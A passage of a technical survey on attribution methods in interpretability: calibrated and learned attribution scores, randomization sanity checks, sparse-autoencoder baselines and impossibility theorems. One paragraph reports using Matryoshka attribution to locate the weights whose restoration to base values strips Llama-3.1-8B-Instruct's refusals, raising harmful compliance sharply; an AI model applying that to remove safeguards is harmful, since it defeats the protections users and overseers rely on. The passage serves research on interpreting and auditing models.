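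Edin and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on finding circuits with GIM. But when Zhang and Wang compared GIM with single patches, its errors on the top five heads were significantly larger than plain attribution patching's on 12 of 13 tasks. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, GIM's error was 54.7%, against 18.1% for attribution patching. On the facts task in Llama-3.1-8B, GIM's overlap with the true top five heads was 24.4%, against 46.2% for attribution patching.

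Zhang and Wang's explanation is that GIM is meant to find faithful circuits of connections, while they measured accuracy on single components. It probably matters more whether components are removed together or one at a time. When a benchmark ablates most of a network, a component's backup is often removed too, so a score that credits both predicts the effect better. The same score is too high when a researcher patches only one head, because the backup still works.

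Two other results fit this explanation. GIM lowered the median error over all heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.6%, so it does harm mainly among the top-ranked heads, where backups probably matter most. It also does well on whole components when a test removes many at once. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, the average CPR for circuits of heads and MLPs was 1.31 with GIM and 0.46 with gradient×input.

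### Calibrating on a few exact patches

Guided-AP, the method that Zhang, Zheng and Wang propose, combines attribution patching with a small number of exact patches. It relies on the observation that many components' errors on one prompt have the same sign. For each layer of MLP neurons, it makes 256 exact measurements. The first 64 are a representative sample, with small and large estimates equally represented, and the method takes the median of their errors. The other 192 go to the neurons with the largest estimates. The final score for neuron i is

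exact effect, if measured; otherwise estimate + median error

If the sampled estimates are typically 0.02 too high, for instance, the method subtracts 0.02 from every unmeasured one.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. The error here is the sum of absolute errors over all neurons divided by the sum of the neurons' absolute effects.

| Method | Error, indirect objects | Error, facts | Seconds per layer, indirect objects |
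|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches on the largest estimates | 1.29% | 1.73% | 2.6 |
| The same, with AtP* estimates | 1.29% | 1.72% | 3.5 |
| Second-order correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Integrated gradients on 256 neurons, 4 points | 1.31% | 1.76% | 73.8 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 1.23% | 2.7 |
| Exact patches on every neuron | 0 | 0 | 125.2 |

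In a larger sample of 100 prompts per task, Guided-AP reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time patching the largest estimates. The method needs to take the median error from a random sample of neurons. When Zhang and colleagues took it from the neurons with the largest estimates, the error nearly doubled on two of the three tasks.

Part of the gain may come from rounding error. Every exact effect is computed by subtracting the output of the same clean run, so an error in that output would shift all of them by the same amount. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the reference effects with a more precise final step, the advantage fell to between 10% and 23%. The gain is also modest in practice, since attribution patching was already within 2% on these neurons. Both Guided-AP and the simpler use of exact patches found nearly all of the ten most important ones. Guided-AP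 is therefore more useful for scoring thousands of small effects accurately than for finding the few most important neurons.

A second version estimates each component's typical error from earlier prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts and used them to correct the average effects of attention heads on 100 new ones. On factual prompts, this reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, with no exact patches on the new prompts. But on indirect-object prompts in one of the models, it raised the error by 52%. They had measured the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt, and a head's error when its estimate is large may not represent its usual error. Where the correction works, they project that the initial measurements become worthwhile after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For fewer prompts, patching the heads with the largest estimates is better.

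### Learning the scores from interventions

Matryoshka attribution drops the gradient estimate of single patches and learns the scores by intervening on many components at once. Each component i has a trainable score s_i, initially zero, while the model's weights stay fixed. At every training step, the method draws a random number k of components to keep and computes

α_i = σ(s_i + c), with c chosen so that the α_i add up to k

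activation used = α_i · (own value) + (1 − α_i) · (value on the counterfactual prompt)

where σ is the logistic function. It then runs the model with these blended activations, measures how well the original answer survives, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. Components that help preserve the answer rise in the ranking. Because k changes at every step, one set of scores has to work for small and large circuits alike, each nested inside the next like the dolls in the name.

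The method is closely related to integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues prove that the first step of plain gradient descent gives, on average, a form of integrated gradients that weights the middle of the path more heavily. The table compares average CPR for circuits of heads and MLPs on the benchmark's validation data. The exact patching figure is a plain mean over the twelve model-task combinations.

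| Method | Average CPR (higher is better) | Passes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.46 | 100–1,000 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 500–5,000 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 1.29 | 3,000–30,000 backward |
| Expected gradients | 1.31 | 100–1,000 backward |
| Exact patching, one component at a time | 1.15 | 63,000–144,000 forward |
| Matryoshka attribution, no learning | 1.33 | 500 backward |
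| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 500 backward |
| Matryoshka attribution, ten times as many steps | 2.30 | 5,000 backward |

Expected gradients matched 30-step integrated gradients with a thirtieth of the passes, so sampling one random point per example seems to use compute better than evaluating many points on each. Matryoshka attribution without learning did about as well as either, so nearly all of its advantage comes from adjusting the scores in response to joint interventions.

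For circuits of connections, Matryoshka attribution uses 5,000 backward passes per task and leads the benchmark's official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. But Arora and colleagues trained its attribution scores to maximise the logit difference, and circuits that outperform the full model score higher on CPR. An average CPR of 5.6 implies a CMD of at least 4.6, compared with an average of 0.07 for EAP-IG-inputs, so these circuits poorly describe how the full model produces the behaviour.

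Because CPR has no upper limit and favours large circuits, Arora and colleagues add a measure called compactness. It is based on how often a circuit prefers the right answer, and it gives small circuits more weight. On that measure, Matryoshka attribution either beat integrated gradients or came close behind, depending on the type of component. When they repeated the training with three random seeds, the results were also stable on most tasks, except for the hard science questions on Llama, where CPR averaged 2.50 with a standard deviation of 0.43.

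Matryoshka attribution can also score a model's weights. Arora and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which refuses harmful requests, and the base model it was trained from. They blended the two models' weights instead of activations from two prompts, and used reinforcement learning to find which weights, if restored to their base values, would most increase harmful compliance, as scored by a separate judge model. Restoring the top 1% of weights raised the model's score on a test of harmful answers from 2.6 to 84.0 and lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 81.0% to 79.5%. With the same objective and the same share of weights, expected gradients reached 59.5 on harmful answers and 76.5% on mathematics. The model's instruction-following score fell from 74.7% to 47.5% with expected gradients, but only to 71.7% with Matryoshka attribution.

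## Randomization tests and what passing them shows

A randomization test checks whether an attribution method's scores depend on what the model learned. Grading the method against patching takes many interventions, but this more basic check needs none. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some attribution methods produce heat maps for an image classifier that look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that outlines objects without using any model. Someone who judges the maps by eye could therefore accept an explanation that has nothing to do with the classifier.

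### The two tests

The first test randomizes the weights. Adebayo and colleagues computed an attribution map for a trained network, replaced the output layer's weights with random values, and computed the map again. They then randomized the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights remained. In a variant, they randomized only one layer. If the map hardly changes, a developer can't use it to debug the model.

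The second test randomizes the training labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network can only do this by memorizing them, and it does no better than chance on new images. If a method produces similar maps for this network and one trained on the true labels, those maps can't explain how images relate to labels.

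The weight test randomized Inception v3, a large image classifier, in 17 steps. It also used a small convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The label test used only the small networks. The main similarity measure was the rank correlation between two maps, computed once with signed scores and once with absolute values. For Inception v3, the weight test also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images, and a comparison of edge directions.

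Two of the methods are specific to image models. Guided backpropagation computes the ordinary gradient but sets negative gradient values to zero at each ReLU (a function that outputs zero for negative inputs). GradCAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map.

| Method | Map under random weights | Map after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
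| Gradient | changes | changes |
| GradCAM | changes | changes, becoming more disconnected |
| Gradient×input, integrated gradients | signs change, outline remains | signs change, outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | almost no change | changes somewhat, but still covers most of the digit |

Guided GradCAM, the product of the two image methods, also produced almost the same maps when the network's weights were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues then applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age from a hand X-ray. The maps from the trained network were virtually indistinguishable from those of a network with completely random weights.

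### Why gradient×input keeps the outline

For the input (0, 3, 0), gradient×input gives the scores (0, 3g, 0), where g is the gradient at the second position. Randomizing the weights can change the size and sign of the middle score, but the other two stay 0. If g is 2 in the trained network and −0.5 in the random one, the middle scores are 6 and −1.5. If we then take absolute values and scale each map to a maximum of 1, both maps become (0, 1, 0).

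Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, so most of its attribution scores are zero for any network. These shared zeros raise rank correlations. In *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) showed that two random positive vectors with zeros in the same half of their positions have a rank correlation above 0.8. For integrated gradients on 50 digits, the correlation between absolute scores from the original and randomized networks stayed near 1. When they left out the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4, close to the 0.42 they got by multiplying the image by two random vectors. It fell to 0 when they kept the signs.

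Sundararajan and Taly were replying to a workshop version of the tests. The main paper reports correlations with and without signs, and it also finds that the signed correlation disappears almost as soon as the top layers are random. The two groups still disagree about the pictures. Adebayo and colleagues worry that an analyst would mistake a map from a random network for a real explanation, while Sundararajan and Taly blame the display, which discards the signs and overall size of the scores.

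If the baseline is black, the zeros that gradient×input assigns to black pixels are correct, because replacing a black pixel with the baseline changes nothing in any network, trained or random. The resulting outline is therefore weak evidence that the method is unfaithful, but it does show that resemblance to the object is not a reason to trust a map.

Gradient maps of convolutional networks can also show outlines without being multiplied by the input. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3×3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over the image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. Within a uniform region, the pattern of active units is constant, so the gradient is too. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

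### The same method on text

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, ran both tests on Inception and on a BERT model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences. They used integrated gradients with and without multiplying by the input at the end. On images, the version without the multiplication was far more sensitive to the weights, with an SSIM about half as high. On text, both versions changed as soon as the first layer was random, and the median cosine similarity to the original explanation was close to zero. Training on shuffled labels also changed the text explanations.

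The difference comes from summing each word's score over the entries of its embedding, where positive and negative terms can cancel. If an embedding is (1, −2) and the gradient is (3, 1), the score is 3 − 2 = 1. With a random gradient of (−1, 2), it is −5. Text also has no equivalent of a black background, because every word has a non-zero embedding. Kokhlikyan and colleagues drew most of their distributions from single inputs and checked them on ten, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the failure of gradient×input on digits shouldn't count against it on language models.

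### The verdict depends on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images in randomization tests. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network should use the digit, and a random network may also respond to it because it is there. The saliency maps for the two networks can then agree even if the attribution method is sensitive to the weights.

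They designed tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere different:

- They deleted the bottom half of half the digits and trained a network to detect the deletion.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy.
- They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one determined the label. They fine-tuned a network to about 77% accuracy on this task.

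Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed on these tasks. For the paired photographs, the fine-tuned network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while maps from a random network and from a pretrained network that had not been fine-tuned highlighted both pictures.

This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights, so the original conclusion was too general. But Yona and Greenfeld compared example maps from trained and entirely random networks by eye. A method that reflects only the early layers could pass, because training on these tasks can change the early layers too. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with the proof by Sixt and colleagues that some backward rules lose information from the later layers. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the requirement may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

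### Noise passes, and faithful maps can look too similar

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two kinds of test. On three image classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each picture with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did substantially better on this test than the gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients, which the randomization test had favoured.

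One cause is that noisy maps score well on the test. Binder and colleagues prove that two unrelated random maps get close to the lowest possible expected SSIM, which counts as the best result. A method that ignored the model and returned fresh random numbers would therefore score extremely well. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so they have an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

The other cause is that randomizing from the top preserves much of the network's behaviour. The network computes g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g is the randomized upper part. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, neither does g(φ(x)), so a faithful method should give that pixel a low score before and after randomization. Strong activations in φ also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed a random neuron, and every activation in one group is at least ten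 times as large as any in the other. If the stronger group's contribution is positive, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is at most about 3%.

Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the network's logits still correlated with the originals and the explanation hardly changed. This was the right result, because the output had hardly changed either. A method could have scored better on the test only by changing its explanation more, which would have made it less faithful.

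They conclude that the test can show whether randomization has any effect on a method's maps, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. They also concede that their own measure is imperfect, because blurring patches creates unusual images. The argument about noise doesn't depend on that measure, and it is enough to rule out using the similarity score to measure quality.

### Two revised tests

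In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two repairs to the randomization test. The smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, so that noise can't make two maps look different. It also randomizes from the input upwards, which destroys the trained early features first. The gradient methods lost the most. The largest SSIM gap between methods narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

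The efficient version doesn't compare the two maps directly. It randomizes the whole network at once and measures how much the map's complexity rises:

score = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, which is high when they are spread evenly over many values. A positive result means that the map's entropy rose when the network's weights were randomized. This version of the test ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient methods, the reverse of the original finding. No method was best across all the networks and datasets.

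Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the tests from 0 to 1, by checking whether results stayed stable under minor disturbances and changed under major ones. Each new version scored higher than the original in 12 of 16 settings, but all the scores were between 0.52 and 0.74. Purely random attributions ranked lower under the efficient version than under the original, as they should, but some real methods occasionally ranked below them.

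The histogram also discards the positions of the scores. If randomizing the network moves a map's one bright pixel to the opposite corner, the entropy stays the same and the result is 0, even though the map has changed completely. The efficient version is therefore useful as a second check on noisy methods, but a poor replacement for comparing maps. Every method in the study changed at least somewhat under randomization, so they all pass by Binder and colleagues' standard.

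### Random networks as a control for language models

Researchers have since applied the tests to transformers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomized an image transformer layer by layer and found large changes in its maps. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) tested a detector that feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer. The maps were meaningless when both parts were randomized, but when only the transformer was, they were noisy and still highlighted some relevant objects, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument about trained lower layers.

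The same idea applies to other ways of reading a model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper tested 300 film-review sentences on a BERT with random weights. Some directions in the activations correlated with sentiment at the usual significance threshold when the analysis did not correct for the number of directions tried. A probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, also predicted sentiment with some success. This can happen because a random network's activations still carry information about the input words, and words like "awful" predict a bad review.

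The paper recommends repeating every analysis on randomized networks and comparing the results. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) requires two null tests of this kind to pass before anyone uses its method to interpret a model's neurons.

### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activations using a much larger set of features, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Its encoder determines which latents are active, and its decoder stores a direction for each latent and adds the active directions to reconstruct the original activation. Researchers hope each latent stands for one concept, which would make latents better units for attribution than neurons. They usually check this by having a language model describe when a latent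 is active and then testing how well the description predicts the latent's activity.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. In the largest model, the description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each word got a new random embedding every time it appeared.

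These scores may well be accurate. A latent that is active only on the word "river" is easy to describe, and a random network preserves enough information about its input for such a latent to exist. Heap and colleagues found that trained and random models do differ in how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, while most latents in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

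Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. They froze either the decoder's or the encoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. In a softer version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives results for one autoencoder design on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how accurately the single best latent predicts a concept, where chance is 0.5. Editing measures whether swapping latents changes one fact about something, such as a city, without changing other facts about it.

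| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match the fully trained autoencoders, but their own significance tests mostly favour full training. Across three layers in two models, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, though the gaps were often small.

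The baselines also leave a lot of room for learning. With a frozen decoder, training still determines when each latent is active, which is what the descriptions are about. The soft constraint also allows large changes. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a chosen feature at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The softly constrained version scored 0.88 on descriptions, against 0.90 with full training. With a frozen encoder, chance largely determines when latents are active, and only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

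The criticism of the benchmarks is still valid. An autoencoder with 73,728 latents will contain some that correlate with a given concept by luck, so a probing score of 0.72 means little without a comparison to a random decoder, which gets 0.69. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. When the features varied realistically in frequency, three of four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) similarly tests whether a benchmark gives worse scores to deliberately broken autoencoders, such as those with random weights or shuffled decoder directions.

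### What passing leaves open

If a method fails the test when the signs of its scores are kept, on a task where trained and random networks should rely on different features, its scores do not depend on the model. Passing is necessary for faithfulness but far from sufficient. Multiplying all of a passing method's scores by −1, or rearranging the pixels of every map in the same fixed order, does not change the rank correlation between the maps from the trained and random networks. The altered method therefore also passes, although its scores are now wrong.

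The tests are equally uninformative about a model that a developer has trained to produce certain attributions. If the developer penalises the gradient at the hospital marker that the chest X-ray classifier relies on, the model might stop using the marker, or it might keep using it through a function that is flat at the marker's usual brightness, where the gradient is zero. In both cases the map will differ from a random network's, so the gradient passes. The penalty may even make passing easier, because it pushes the map towards a pattern that a random network is unlikely to produce. Shuffling the labels doesn't help either, since it involves training a different model.

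A test for this case would have to compare attributions with interventions before and after training. Suppose the marker initially scores 4, and covering it lowers the logit by 4. After training, it scores 0.1. If covering it now lowers the logit by 0.2, the model has mostly stopped relying on the marker and the score is still roughly right. If covering it still lowers the logit by 3.8, the model has kept the shortcut and the score has become misleading.

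The natural control is a copy of the model trained for just as long without the penalty, because ordinary training can also change how well an attribution method works. The penalised features need a separate check, since a correlation over the whole image could stay high even if the scores for those few features became inaccurate. The interventions should include replacement values that the loss never used. They should also remove features both singly and together, in case the model has learned to rely on one when another is missing.

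For a frozen scorer, the equivalent test would be to intervene on the scorer with outputs from before and after the other model's training, and check whether the attributions predict the effects equally well in both cases.

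## How attributions and behaviour can come apart

The hospital marker's attribution score can fall without the chest X-ray classifier relying on it any less. Experiments in 2019 and 2020 confirmed that attribution maps can change while predictions stay the same. A few small examples show how this can happen and which attributions avoid each problem.

### Adding the same amount to every logit

A softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels when the softmax divides by their sum. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding any function of the input, g(x), to every logit also leaves the probabilities, the loss and the gradient of the loss unchanged. But it adds ∇g(x) to the gradient of each logit.

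Suppose the X-ray classifier has two inputs, a shadow on the lung (s) and the marker (m), each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. Its logits are 2s + 3m for "disease" and 0 for "healthy". We can subtract 3m from both logits.

| | Original | After adding −3m to both logits |
|---|---|---|
| Disease logit | 2s + 3m | 2s |
| Healthy logit | 0 | −3m |
| Gradient of the disease logit at the marker | 3 | 0 |
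| Gradient of the logit difference at the marker | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient of the log-probability of disease at the marker (s = m = 1) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Probability of disease, marker visible | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Probability of disease, marker covered | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The gradient of the disease logit at the marker drops to zero, although the classifier relies on the marker exactly as before. An ablation measured on the same logit would not detect this reliance either, because the new disease logit is 2 whether or not the marker is covered. A causal test can therefore agree with a misleading attribution if both use a single logit. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the effect of erasure by the change in probability or accuracy instead.

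A logit difference avoids the problem because g cancels: (f_i + g) − (f_j + g) = f_i − f_j. Log-probabilities avoid it as well. Their gradient is

∇ log p_i = ∇f_i − Σ_j p_j ∇f_j

and since the probabilities sum to one, ∇g appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

However, the log-probability's gradient at the marker is only 0.02, because the classifier is already confident and the softmax is nearly flat there. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) suggests using probabilities for methods that integrate along a path and logits for methods whose gradients tend to vanish. For the latter, a logit difference seems better than a single logit, since it avoids both the shift and the flat softmax. But it compares only two answers, so in a language model it can miss a feature that raises "Rome" and "Paris" equally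 relative to every other token.

Single-logit gradients look meaningful in ordinary networks, which is strange if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret explain this by treating exp(f_i(x)) as an unnormalised estimate of how likely the image x is within class i. Adding g changes how likely the image is overall, but not which class it probably belongs to. They found evidence that gradients are more informative when this implicit estimate is close to the real distribution of images. They don't explain why ordinary training would make the two match, so a developer can't count on the match surviving further training.

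### When the gradient shrinks as the effect grows

Choosing the right output doesn't help if the function is flat at the input. An example is f(x) = tanh(wx), which levels off at −1 and 1, measured at x = 1.

| w | Gradient at x = 1 | Fall in output when x flips to −1 | Integrated gradients from x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

Raising w from 1 to 3 cuts the gradient by more than 90% but increases the effect of flipping the input by about 30%. Gradient×input has the same problem, because the input is 1 and so the two scores are equal.

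This matters for training because a gradient penalty can make a model rely more on the feature it penalises. The gradient at x = 1 is w(1 − tanh²w), which rises until w is about 0.77 and then falls. From w = 1, a training step that lowers the gradient therefore raises w, which increases the model's dependence on the feature. The task loss may well raise w too, since a larger w makes the model more confident.

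Integrated gradients captures the full effect because it also measures the slope between the two inputs, which reaches 3 at x = 0 when w = 3. Four evenly spaced points, at −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, already give 1.92. In training, choosing the points at random would be safer, because a model could otherwise become flat at the fixed points and steep between them. The baseline also has to match the change being studied. A baseline of x = 0 would give scores of 0.76 and 0.995, which are correct for moving the input to 0 but about half the effect of flipping it.

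A gradient can also be large when the effect is tiny. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of adding ε sin(mx) to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its gradient can change by as much as 10.

### Features that always agree in training

Training data constrain a function only where there are data. If the shadow (x₁) and the marker (x₂) always have the same value in training, all four of these functions fit the data equally well.

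| Function | Gradient | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 0) | Share of squared gradient pointing off the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3x₂ | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 103x₁ − 100x₂ | (103, −100) | 3 | 103 | 0.9998 |
| 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

Each gradient is accurate for its own function. The functions behave differently only on inputs that have the shadow or the marker but not both, and a test set drawn from the same hospitals contains no such inputs. Unchanged test accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model still relies on the same features.

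Researchers call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that equally accurate networks may rely on different evidence even when they make the same predictions. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) gives an example with policies, which are models that choose a series of actions. A formal verification tool confirmed that the policies behaved identically in their original environment, but saliency methods gave them different attributions. When the environment changed, the policies behaved differently. In this case, the attributions revealed a real difference that did not show in the policies' original behaviour.

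Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when equally good models rank correlated features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay stable across retraining and order every pair of features. They checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. They also found that SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, gave unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the scores of at least 25 models made reversals rare, but it gives interchangeable features a tie and describes the average of those models, while a developer usually deploys only one.

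Another option is to score the two features as a group. Moving both from 0 to 1 raises the output by 3 under all four functions, so the group's score stays the same while the individual scores vary. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes grouped attributions after proving that scores for single features can fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. But a group score can't show whether the model uses the shadow or the marker, which is what the developer of the X-ray classifier needs to know.

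An attribution penalty can favour one model over others that fit the data equally well. Penalising the gradient with respect to x₂ favours 3x₁ over the other three functions in the table, but it doesn't rule out 3x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)². The squared term and its gradient are both zero wherever x₁ = x₂, so this function also fits the data and has zero gradient with respect to x₂ there. But covering the marker changes its output from 3 to 13.

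### Off-manifold robustness

One way to make gradients less arbitrary is to require the model to be insensitive in directions that the data never vary in. Training data usually lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space, called the data manifold. In the example it is the line x₁ = x₂. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, define a model as off-manifold robust if

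E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ

where u is random noise, u_off is the part of it at right angles to the manifold, and ρ is small. They prove that for very small noise, this ratio equals the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold, which is the last column of the table above. If ρ is 0, only 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ qualifies among functions of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ that fit the data. The condition therefore removes the ambiguity, and the gradient follows from the data.

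Srinivas and colleagues connect this to the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best classifier possible given full knowledge of how the data arise. That classifier is undefined off the manifold, so they assume a slightly noisy version of the data that covers the whole input space. Under this assumption, they prove that the classifier's gradients highlight only the "signal", the parts of the input that carry information about the label.

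Ordinary training doesn't produce this condition. Srinivas and colleagues found that networks trained on a standard set of small photographs with little or no regularisation were more sensitive to random changes off the manifold than along it. Moderate robustness training reversed this, but too much made the networks insensitive to real differences between images and lowered their accuracy.

Even when the condition holds, the gradient doesn't distinguish a shortcut from the intended feature. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, say that sand behind camels counts as signal if it correlates with the label. The same would be true of the hospital marker. They also show that erasing features can recover the signal only if the model is robust to having everything except the signal erased.

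The theorem about gradients also covers only very small changes. Adding 10(x₁ − x₂)² to 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ leaves the gradient on the data perfectly aligned, but raises the output at (1, 0) from 1.5 to 11.5. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that gradients can approximate the effects of larger changes if the model is either nearly linear over the change or off-manifold robust. The second condition seems too weak. If the data for tanh(3x) fill the whole line, there are no off-manifold directions, so the model is trivially robust, but its gradient at x = 1 is still misleading.

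### The impossibility theorem

Integrated gradients handles the tanh example because its scores add up to the whole change in the model's output from the baseline. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this property, called completeness, makes the method unreliable for questions about the model's behaviour near the input. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, where linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

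The first assumption is that the feature can vary within an interval around its current value, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range being asked about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in any specified way within that range and follow straight lines outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

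One dimension is enough to show the idea of the proof. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0, and suppose a user wants to know how f behaves between 0.9 and 1.1. With only one feature, completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0).

| Model | Slope between 0.9 and 1.1 | f(1) | f(0) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | −5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

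A small increase in x raises the output of A, lowers the output of B and leaves the output of C unchanged, yet all three get a score of 2. D behaves exactly like A near the input but gets a score of 0. A feature can therefore have a positive score even when raising it doesn't raise the output, and a score of zero even when the output depends on it.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem in terms of a test that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour. In the worst case over all models in the class,

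specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

which is no better than guessing. For example, a test guaranteed to catch 90% of models that depend on a watermark would also raise a false alarm at least 90% of the time on some models that ignore it.

Integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity, so the theorem doesn't show that the two are incompatible, although Caraker and colleagues describe it that way. The score is also correct about the baseline, since f(1) − f(0) in the table is exactly the effect of replacing 1 with 0. However, a penalty that drove the marker's score to zero could produce something like model D, where dimming the marker slightly changes the output but replacing it with the baseline doesn't. An ablation that used the same baseline would miss the effect of dimming.

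A worst case over all networks may not represent the networks that training produces, and Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. First, for the simple family ax^n − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the sign of the score at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to infer whether small changes to a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. This may be partly because the experiments tested one pixel at a time, and a single pixel rarely has much effect.

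### What the theorem leaves possible

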